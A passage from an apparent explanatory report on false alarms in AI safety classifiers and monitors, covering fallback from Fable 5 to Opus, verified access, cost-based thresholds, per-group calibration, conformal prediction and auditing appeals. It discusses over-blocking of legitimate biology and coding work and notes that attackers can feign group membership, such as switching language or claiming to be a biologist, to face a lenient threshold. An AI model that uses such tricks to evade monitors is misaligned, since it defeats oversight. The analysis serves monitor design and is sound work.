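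The user then pays separately for Opus's answer, so a biologist whose legitimate request falls back to Opus can pay for both the refusal and the answer. Switching models adds a cost because the new model has to process the conversation again, and Anthropic gives a credit for part of it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flag then pauses the conversation.

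### The arguments over deliberate over-blocking

Anthropic's main argument is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. The company also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the many people who never ask about biology. On this view, a biologist whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before the launch, when Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best generally available model.

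That is mostly right for somebody typing questions into a chat window. It is less true of a researcher whose automated job stops because of a refusal, or of a patient who gets half an answer. Specialists also fall behind people in other fields who get the new model. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made the broader criticism that the limits on AI development would let Anthropic use its best model for that work while denying it to others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

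Over-blocking is easiest to justify when the model can do something dangerous that other tools cannot. Anthropic makes that claim for biology, although the evidence comes largely from its own tests. The claim is much weaker for the behaviour that the July classifier targeted, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. An attacker could have used one of those models, while programmers using Fable 5 got more false alarms. But Anthropic was trying to get the export controls lifted, and programmers would have been worse off with no access to Fable 5 than with a version that fell back too often.

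Adiniaev and colleagues propose that developers and auditors report fallbacks and interrupted answers alongside answer quality each time a model changes. Specialists would then know whether a model will answer them before they rely on it, though the reports would not settle how cautious a developer should be.

### Who can get verified access

Verification programmes let a developer relax safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. These checks provide evidence that is missing from the text of a request, much as the remote address helped distinguish the unauthorised agent from its harmless counterpart.

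Anthropic has two such programmes. In September, its Cyber Verification Program gave defenders access to some less capable models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and the company planned to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants for Mythos 5.1. It relaxes the safeguards for professional life sciences research and development but leaves the others in place, so a biologist whose software work resembles hacking could still trigger the cybersecurity classifier.

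At that point, only some US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. A vaccine researcher in Europe or Africa could not get it, however good their credentials, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include partners abroad. In November, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had recently expanded both programmes and that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Fable 5.2 kept its strong safeguards in both fields for everyone else. An independent researcher or a student may have a harmless reason to ask the same questions but no organisation to apply through.

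OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards for biologists through their institutions. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. These requirements favour large, well-funded laboratories, which are more likely to have a contract with OpenAI and staff who can document their controls. A biologist at a small institute without a contract would still face the standard safeguards, even if their research was harmless.

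## Setting and testing thresholds

For each of the monitors described so far, somebody had to decide how suspicious a case must look before the monitor acts. The table compares the main cases.

| Monitor | Signal | Harmless cases flagged more often | Consequence | Route to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filters for prompts | Text that a model predicts poorly | Probably code, web addresses and mathematics | Refusal or a further check | Rewording the prompt |
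| Sophos's rules against intruders | Resemblance to known attacks | Actions by coding agents | Blocked action | Sophos narrows the rule |
| AI-text detectors | Predictable text, or resemblance to AI text | Learners of English and speakers of some dialects, depending on the detector | Accusation of cheating | Disputing the score with an instructor |
| Hate-speech classifiers | Resemblance to posts labelled abusive | African American English and reclaimed slurs | Removal of a post or account | Appeal to the platform |
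| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Resemblance to past cases that deserved investigation | Non-Dutch applicants at first, then Dutch applicants and women | Investigation of finances and home | Three employees handle each case |
| DWP's model for benefit advances | Score from a trained classifier | Older people and non-UK nationals | Typically a day's delay | Staff decide without seeing the score |
| Fable 5's classifiers | Subject of the request | Biologists, security engineers and patients | Answer from a weaker model | Bug reports, retraining, verified access for some |

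The corrections that helped the most people came from those who could see many alarms at once, such as the engineers who narrowed an old rule at Sophos and those who rewrote the biology rules at Anthropic. A student or account holder can usually contest only their own case.

### What carries over to monitors of AI systems

The causes of false alarms are similar across fields. A monitor of AI agents can flag a rare task for the same reason that an outlier detector flags a small group of people. But four other things differ enough between fields that a threshold from one may be wrong in another.

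The first is the labels. Researchers who test an AI-text detector can use essays from before ChatGPT and be confident that people wrote them. But confirmed misconduct by AI systems is scarce, so researchers mostly stage it, as they did with the quirky models and the backdoors. A miss rate measured on staged misconduct may not hold for real misconduct. False-positive rates are easier to measure because harmless work is plentiful and operators can log all of it.

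Base rates differ even more. Take a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. If 7% of cases are bad, about the share that Amsterdam's caseworkers had flagged, its precision is 87%. Precision falls to 10% at the fraud rate in the simulated card payments (0.12%), and to 0.9% if one case in 10,000 is bad. Coding agents may misbehave even less often than that.

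The harm from failing to detect misuse is fairly easy to estimate for a stolen card but very hard for help with a biological weapon. A developer who fears a catastrophe can reasonably accept far more false alarms than a bank would.

It also matters whether the monitor has flagged a person or a model. An agent that is wrongly refused can try another way, and its user loses a little time, but a benefit claimant who is wrongly flagged may lose a week's food money. Operators can set separate thresholds for different programming languages without discriminating, whereas separate thresholds for men and women may be illegal. But thousands of copies of one model behave alike, so a single mistaken rule can stop all of them on the same day. When the monitor checks a user's requests to a model, the person flagged is a customer, with much the same grievance as someone whose bank has declined a payment.

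### The cost rule

Suppose a case has a probability q of being misbehaviour. Flagging it costs C_false if it is harmless, and passing it costs C_miss if it is not. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- flag: (1 − q) × C_false
- pass: q × C_miss

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − q) × C_false is less than q × C_miss, and rearranging this gives

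flag when q > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and the operator should accept up to 19 false alarms at the margin for each case of real misbehaviour caught. The rule has no separate term for the base rate because q already includes it.

The rule can justify almost any amount of blocking if C_miss is set high enough. If a miss is treated as a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and a classifier would have to flag nearly every question about viruses. Checking whether a score of one in a million is accurate would take millions of labelled cases. C_miss should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. That harm was presumably small for the work that Anthropic's July classifier blocked, since weaker models could do the same work.

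A policy cap limits the false-positive rate directly, so nobody has to state how bad it is to miss a case of misbehaviour. But any choice of cap still implies a judgement about that, because a stricter cap lets more misbehaviour through.

### Why the score must be calibrated in every group

The cost rule compares the probability of misbehaviour with a threshold, but a monitor gives only a score. If the score is calibrated on average but not within each group, the rule gives the wrong answer for some cases. Suppose C_false is 1 and C_miss is 19, so the threshold is 5%, and a monitor gives a score of 10% to cases from two groups. In the common group, 10% of these cases are misbehaviour, so flagging them is right, but in the rare group only 2% are. Flagging a case from the rare group therefore has an expected cost of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for passing it.

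Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured this problem across languages. They tested 25 open language models that developers had tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The models answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, their accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points but their confidence fell by only 1.8, so they became overconfident, most of all in Swahili.

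The researchers then set a threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were correct. With the same thresholds, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct, so the error rate doubled. Resetting the threshold for each language mostly fixed this. Average accuracy rose to 93.7% with 50 labelled questions per language and 94.9% with 500. The models then accepted fewer answers, 60% in Tamil compared with 85% in English, and a person or another system would have to handle the rest.

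These figures include all types of error, not only false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that, at the same threshold, both sizes of an open safety classifier had a higher false-positive rate in every non-English language group than in English.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Perfect calibration would still leave groups with different error rates if they misbehave at different rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

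- calibration within groups: a score of 50% means 50% in each group
- balance for the negative class: harmless people have the same average score in each group
- balance for the positive class: misbehaving people have the same average score in each group

They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the monitor predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the conditions hold approximately, one of those two situations must hold approximately too.

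For example, a monitor might give everybody in two groups either a 50% or a 10% probability of misbehaving, and flag those with 50%. Suppose these probabilities are exactly right in both groups, so that half of those flagged in each group are misbehaving, as are a tenth of those not flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score of 50% | 500, of whom 250 misbehaved | 250, of whom 125 misbehaved |
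| Score of 10% | 500, of whom 50 misbehaved | 750, of whom 75 misbehaved |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of harmless people | 24% | 16% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 16% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 38% |

A flagged person is equally likely to have misbehaved in either group, but a harmless person is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. The monitor could lower group A's false-positive rate to 16% by randomly ignoring more than half of that group's high scores. It would then avoid flagging about 140 harmless people but miss about 140 who misbehaved.

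Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for flags instead of scores, using the formula that links the false-positive rate to the base rate, precision and detection rate. The paper examines COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, and with equal precision and detection rates, the formula gives a false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

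Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what to do with such a gap. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates do not themselves make a procedure unfair, and that moving a threshold away from the point that minimises harm from errors must increase that harm. It accepts that people may object if a procedure exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that group error rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group, so they can differ even when everyone is held to the same threshold on an accurate score. Both arguments assume that the score is accurate and the base rates are real, but arrest records and past welfare investigations are weak evidence of either.

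Many of the gaps described in earlier sections also involve no such conflict. DWP's model referred people aged 55 to 65 more often than younger claimants, and its referrals of the older group were correct less often. Raising the threshold for that group would probably improve both measures. The conflict matters less when misbehaviour is very rare, because most flags in either group are then likely to be false alarms.

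### A separate threshold for each group

If all of a group's scores are too high, the simplest remedy is to give the group a higher threshold. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) describes how a developer can search for the best threshold for each group using data held out from training. The outlier detector in the earlier example adds 4.6 units to every score in a small group, so raising that group's threshold by 4.6 units removes the penalty exactly. Changing the threshold cannot help where the monitor ranks cases within the group badly, as PolyGuard did with Arabic.

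Conformal prediction is a way to choose these thresholds without knowing anything about misbehaviour. It needs only harmless examples from the group. For a new case x, the operator counts how many of the group's n examples score at least as high, and calculates

p(x) = (1 + number scoring at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

The monitor flags a case if p(x) is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate. With 99 harmless examples and a limit of 5%, it flags the case if at most four examples score at least as high, which puts the case among the top five of 100. If the case is harmless and comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being flagged. Ties can only lower that chance. The argument does not depend on how the monitor works or whether its scores are calibrated.

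Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Toward None*, showed that doing this separately for each group gives each group the promised error rate. They applied it to ranges around a predicted number, such as a student's future grades, but the same ranking argument works for alarms. The model can learn from everybody's data, and only the last step is done separately for each group. A group with little data gets wider ranges, which show that the model's predictions for that group are less certain.

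AI-text detectors can group texts by length, which requires no personal information. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, found that longer texts got higher scores, so a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging long human texts missed many short AI texts. They sorted human-written texts into length bands and set a threshold for each. This kept false positives within the chosen limit and caught more AI text than a single conformal threshold.

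The examples used to set a threshold have to match the people the monitor will judge. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) set eight AI-text detectors to flag 5% of informal human writing. The four strongest detectors then flagged 71% to 98% of another set of human texts, and the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

Even when the guarantee holds, it can greatly lower the detection rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on phishing and spam emails. They set a limit of 1% false positives and used 2,000 harmless emails as examples. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, the ordinary threshold wrongly flagged 4% of harmless emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and the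 researchers would reject that version for use.

This happened because GPT-4o gave the emails only ten different scores. A threshold can go only between two of those scores, and the first position that met the limit was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and a detection rate of 73.2%. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with monitors of AI agents. Of its 48 monitors, 25 raised no alarm on any test task when false alarms were limited to 10%, because successful tasks reached the highest risk level too often.

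### Groups that are unknown, small or easy to feign

An operator cannot apply a group threshold without knowing which group a person belongs to. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* describes this problem for essays. Asking people about their first language or a disability is intrusive, and many will not answer.

Operators can instead use groups they can observe, such as the language of a message, its length, or the tools an agent has. Where labels are missing, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) suggests grouping questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. This could separate virology from poetry without asking who the user is, but it probably couldn't separate native speakers from fluent learners. The remaining option is to set one threshold high enough to protect the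 group with the highest scores. In the earlier example of a student with a plain style, that meant missing 43% of AI-written essays.

People also belong to several groups at once. According to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the basic group method is exact but does not allow overlaps, so a developer who cares about both language and profession would need a separate set of examples for each combination. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one of the newer methods that handle overlaps and tests it on toxic comments and other data. The method's error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

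These methods also work poorly for small groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound whose allowance for error is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases, so the allowance is 50 times as large for a group that makes up 1% of cases as for one that makes up half. An operator can merge similar small groups to get a more reliable threshold for the merged group, but that threshold will suit each original group less well.

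A lenient threshold also attracts people who want to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in most groups but only 60% in a group with a more lenient threshold. If all attackers pretend to belong to that group, the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. An attacker can do this in one sentence by switching language or claiming to be a biologist. Group thresholds are safer when membership is hard to fake, as with verified access, or when the operator assigns it. For example, a monitor of AI agents could choose a threshold based on the task the operator assigned and ignore the agent's own description of what it is doing.

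### How much evidence a low error rate needs

Developers often report that a monitor raised no false alarms in a test. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the test. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Rates that make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value of r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n.

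| Harmless cases, none flagged | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With one false alarm in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The test cases must be independent. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the false positive rate if each passage counts separately. But the passages came from 99 authors, with five from each. If a detector tends to treat all of an author's passages alike, the bound is closer to 3%.

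Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same arithmetic to monitors that read the activations of AI agents. An operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of harmless cases, or 29 for a 10% limit. Conformal prediction can set a threshold for the 5% limit with only 19 examples, but its guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples. A threshold set from one particular set of 19 has a 38% chance of flagging more than 5% of harmless cases. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples for a 1% limit.

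One of Gao's tests had 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few for either limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao treats this as a refusal to decide rather than reporting a false-positive rate of zero. Another test had enough cases, but the thresholds flagged harmless attempts in 18.7% to 20% of test cases, when they were meant to flag at most 10%. That difference is too large to be chance, so the cases used to set the thresholds evidently differed from those in the test, and a larger sample of the same kind would not have helped.

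Operators also need to decide whether to count false alarms per check or per task. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless checks flags 40% of harmless tasks that involve ten independent checks. Gao solves this by taking the highest score from each harmless task and setting the threshold on those scores.

All these numbers apply to each group separately. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1% in each of ten groups needs 300 harmless cases from each, even if the monitor flags none of them. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 30,000 cases to include 300 from that group, so seeking out its members' work takes much less effort.

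Du and colleagues compared language-model translations of English tests with human translations in 23 combinations of test and language, and the models being tested did better on the machine translation every time. In Tamil reading comprehension, they scored 15.3 percentage points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the machine translation. A developer who used only machine translations would underestimate how poorly a monitor works for Tamil speakers.

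### Why the worst-served group looks worse than it is

Many audits make the opposite mistake. They report the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, which overestimates the true difference on average, even when the monitor treats every group equally.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless cases in each of two groups, and an auditor tests 100 from each. Chance might produce 8 false alarms in one group and 13 in the other. The higher rate minus the lower can never be negative, so these chance differences don't cancel out over many audits, and they average 3.4 percentage points. With more groups, the auditor compares the highest and lowest of a larger set of rates, so the average gap grows. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for groups that all had a true error rate of 10%.

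| Groups compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 12.9 points | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 15.5 points | 11.1 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that several common measures of inequality between groups have this problem, including the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

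expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, adds further random variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On a standard census dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

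A permutation test can also show how much of a gap is due to chance. The auditor shuffles the results among the groups, keeping each group's size, and records the gap between the best and worst groups. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is what to expect if the group made no difference. Sabadin and colleagues did this with the larger Qwen3Guard model. The share of harmless sentences it flagged differed by 11.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages, and chance alone would have produced a gap of about 11.6. Its miss rates differed by 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. There was therefore strong evidence that the model was more likely to miss harmful content in some languages than in others, but no good evidence that its false alarm rate varied by language.

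The expected gaps were so large partly because the test sentences came from few templates. The implicitly hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates in each language, and sentences from the same template are not independent.

A small test may miss a real difference in how a monitor treats groups, so finding a gap no larger than chance does not prove that it treats them equally. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if most groups have a 10% error rate, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with a 20% rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. Gao found that one monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, compared with 2.7% overall. The Slack rate comes from two false alarms in 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%.

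Some auditors respond by dropping small groups, as New York City's rules for hiring tools allow. Lum and colleagues warn that this further marginalises people whom the audit should protect. Reporting each group's rate with its margin of error at least shows which groups need a larger sample. Auditors add further error when they have to guess people's groups from names or addresses, but *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that sample size is likely to matter more in very small groups.

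### What to do after a flag

A monitor that can only pass or block has to use one threshold for everything. A milder response in between can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the costs, in pounds, are as follows.

| Response | Cost if the case is harmless | Cost if it is misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 1,000 |
| Human review | 5 | 100 |
| Block | 50 | 0 |

The £100 is included because reviewers sometimes miss misbehaviour. If the operator can only pass or block cases, the cost rule sets the threshold for blocking at 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. If review is also available, comparing expected costs shows that the operator should pass cases with a probability below about 0.6%, review those between 0.6% and 31%, and block the rest. Most people whom the first monitor would have blocked by mistake now wait for a review, and reviewers catch some misbehaviour that it would have passed.

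Bista and colleagues build such steps into their email filter. The filter may send up to 10% of harmless emails to an analyst or a stricter response, send up to 1% to a specialist or a stricter response, and block up to 0.5%, provided that somebody can undo the block. Under the 10% limit, a company with 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, could still have up to 4,950 harmless emails a day that need a person's attention.

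Which response is best depends on what it can find out and what it costs an innocent person.

An automatic second check is fast, needs few resources and suits models particularly well. It should use different evidence from the first check, such as a remote address, a confirmation from the user or a list of the team's own servers.

Human reviewers can consider context, but only if they have time and a reason to doubt the monitor. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous actions. They were not under the time pressure of a real job, but they also had little reason to expect danger. Hiding the monitor's score, as DWP does, makes it harder for reviewers to simply agree with the monitor. Mixing in random unflagged cases also helps, because reviewers then cannot assume that every case is suspicious.

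A delay works when an action can wait but its harm cannot be undone, as with deleting a database or sending a large payment. It gives the owner a chance to object. Waiting usually matters little for an AI agent, but it may do severe harm to somebody who needs a benefit.

Blocking is right when misbehaviour is very likely or the harm would be immediate. A block should cover as little as possible, so that somebody who makes a suspicious payment does not also lose access to their email. A punishment needs stronger evidence than a temporary block because it would harm an innocent person far more. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* argues that a detection score should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case.

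### What successful appeals reveal

Each successful appeal identifies a probable false alarm, so the number of successful appeals gives a rough minimum for the number of false alarms. If reviewers overturn 160 of 1,000 flags and seldom overturn correct ones, roughly 160 or more of the flags were wrong. Companies sometimes cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their monitors are accurate, but a low minimum doesn't rule out many more false alarms. Appeals can also show what causes false alarms, as when several disease researchers report that the same word triggers a classifier.

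The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the total number of false alarms, because many people who could appeal do not. Hiding the appeal button, for example, would lower the number of successful appeals without preventing any false alarms. Differences between groups can also mislead. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 500 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 40% appeal. In the second, where fewer people know the language of the form, 5% do. If reviewers correct four-fifths of the mistakes appealed to them, the company records 160 successful appeals from the first group and 20 from the second, and wrongly concludes that the second group has far fewer false alarms.

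The success rate of appeals also depends on the reviewers. If they misread a dialect the same way the monitor does, they will reject valid appeals, and the monitor will seem more accurate for speakers of that dialect than it is. People who never learn of a flag cannot appeal it, as with Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development. AI agents don't usually complain either, although their operators can count how often users override a block.

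Appeals alone cannot give a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless cases that the monitor passed. They also do not reveal misses, because people appeal only flagged cases.

Using successful appeals to adjust a threshold can preserve these gaps. Bista and colleagues warn that "confirmed legitimate" emails are not a random sample, because the filter cleared them, an analyst reviewed them or a customer vouched for them. A conformal threshold based on these emails protects people who resemble those whose emails were confirmed. People who gave up on appealing are missing from the examples, so the next threshold may flag them again.

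An operator can estimate the share of flags that are mistaken by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anybody appealed. With 200 flags from each group, the estimate for each has a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points. To estimate the false-positive rate and the miss rate, the operator also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged cases, though finding rare misses this way takes a very large sample.
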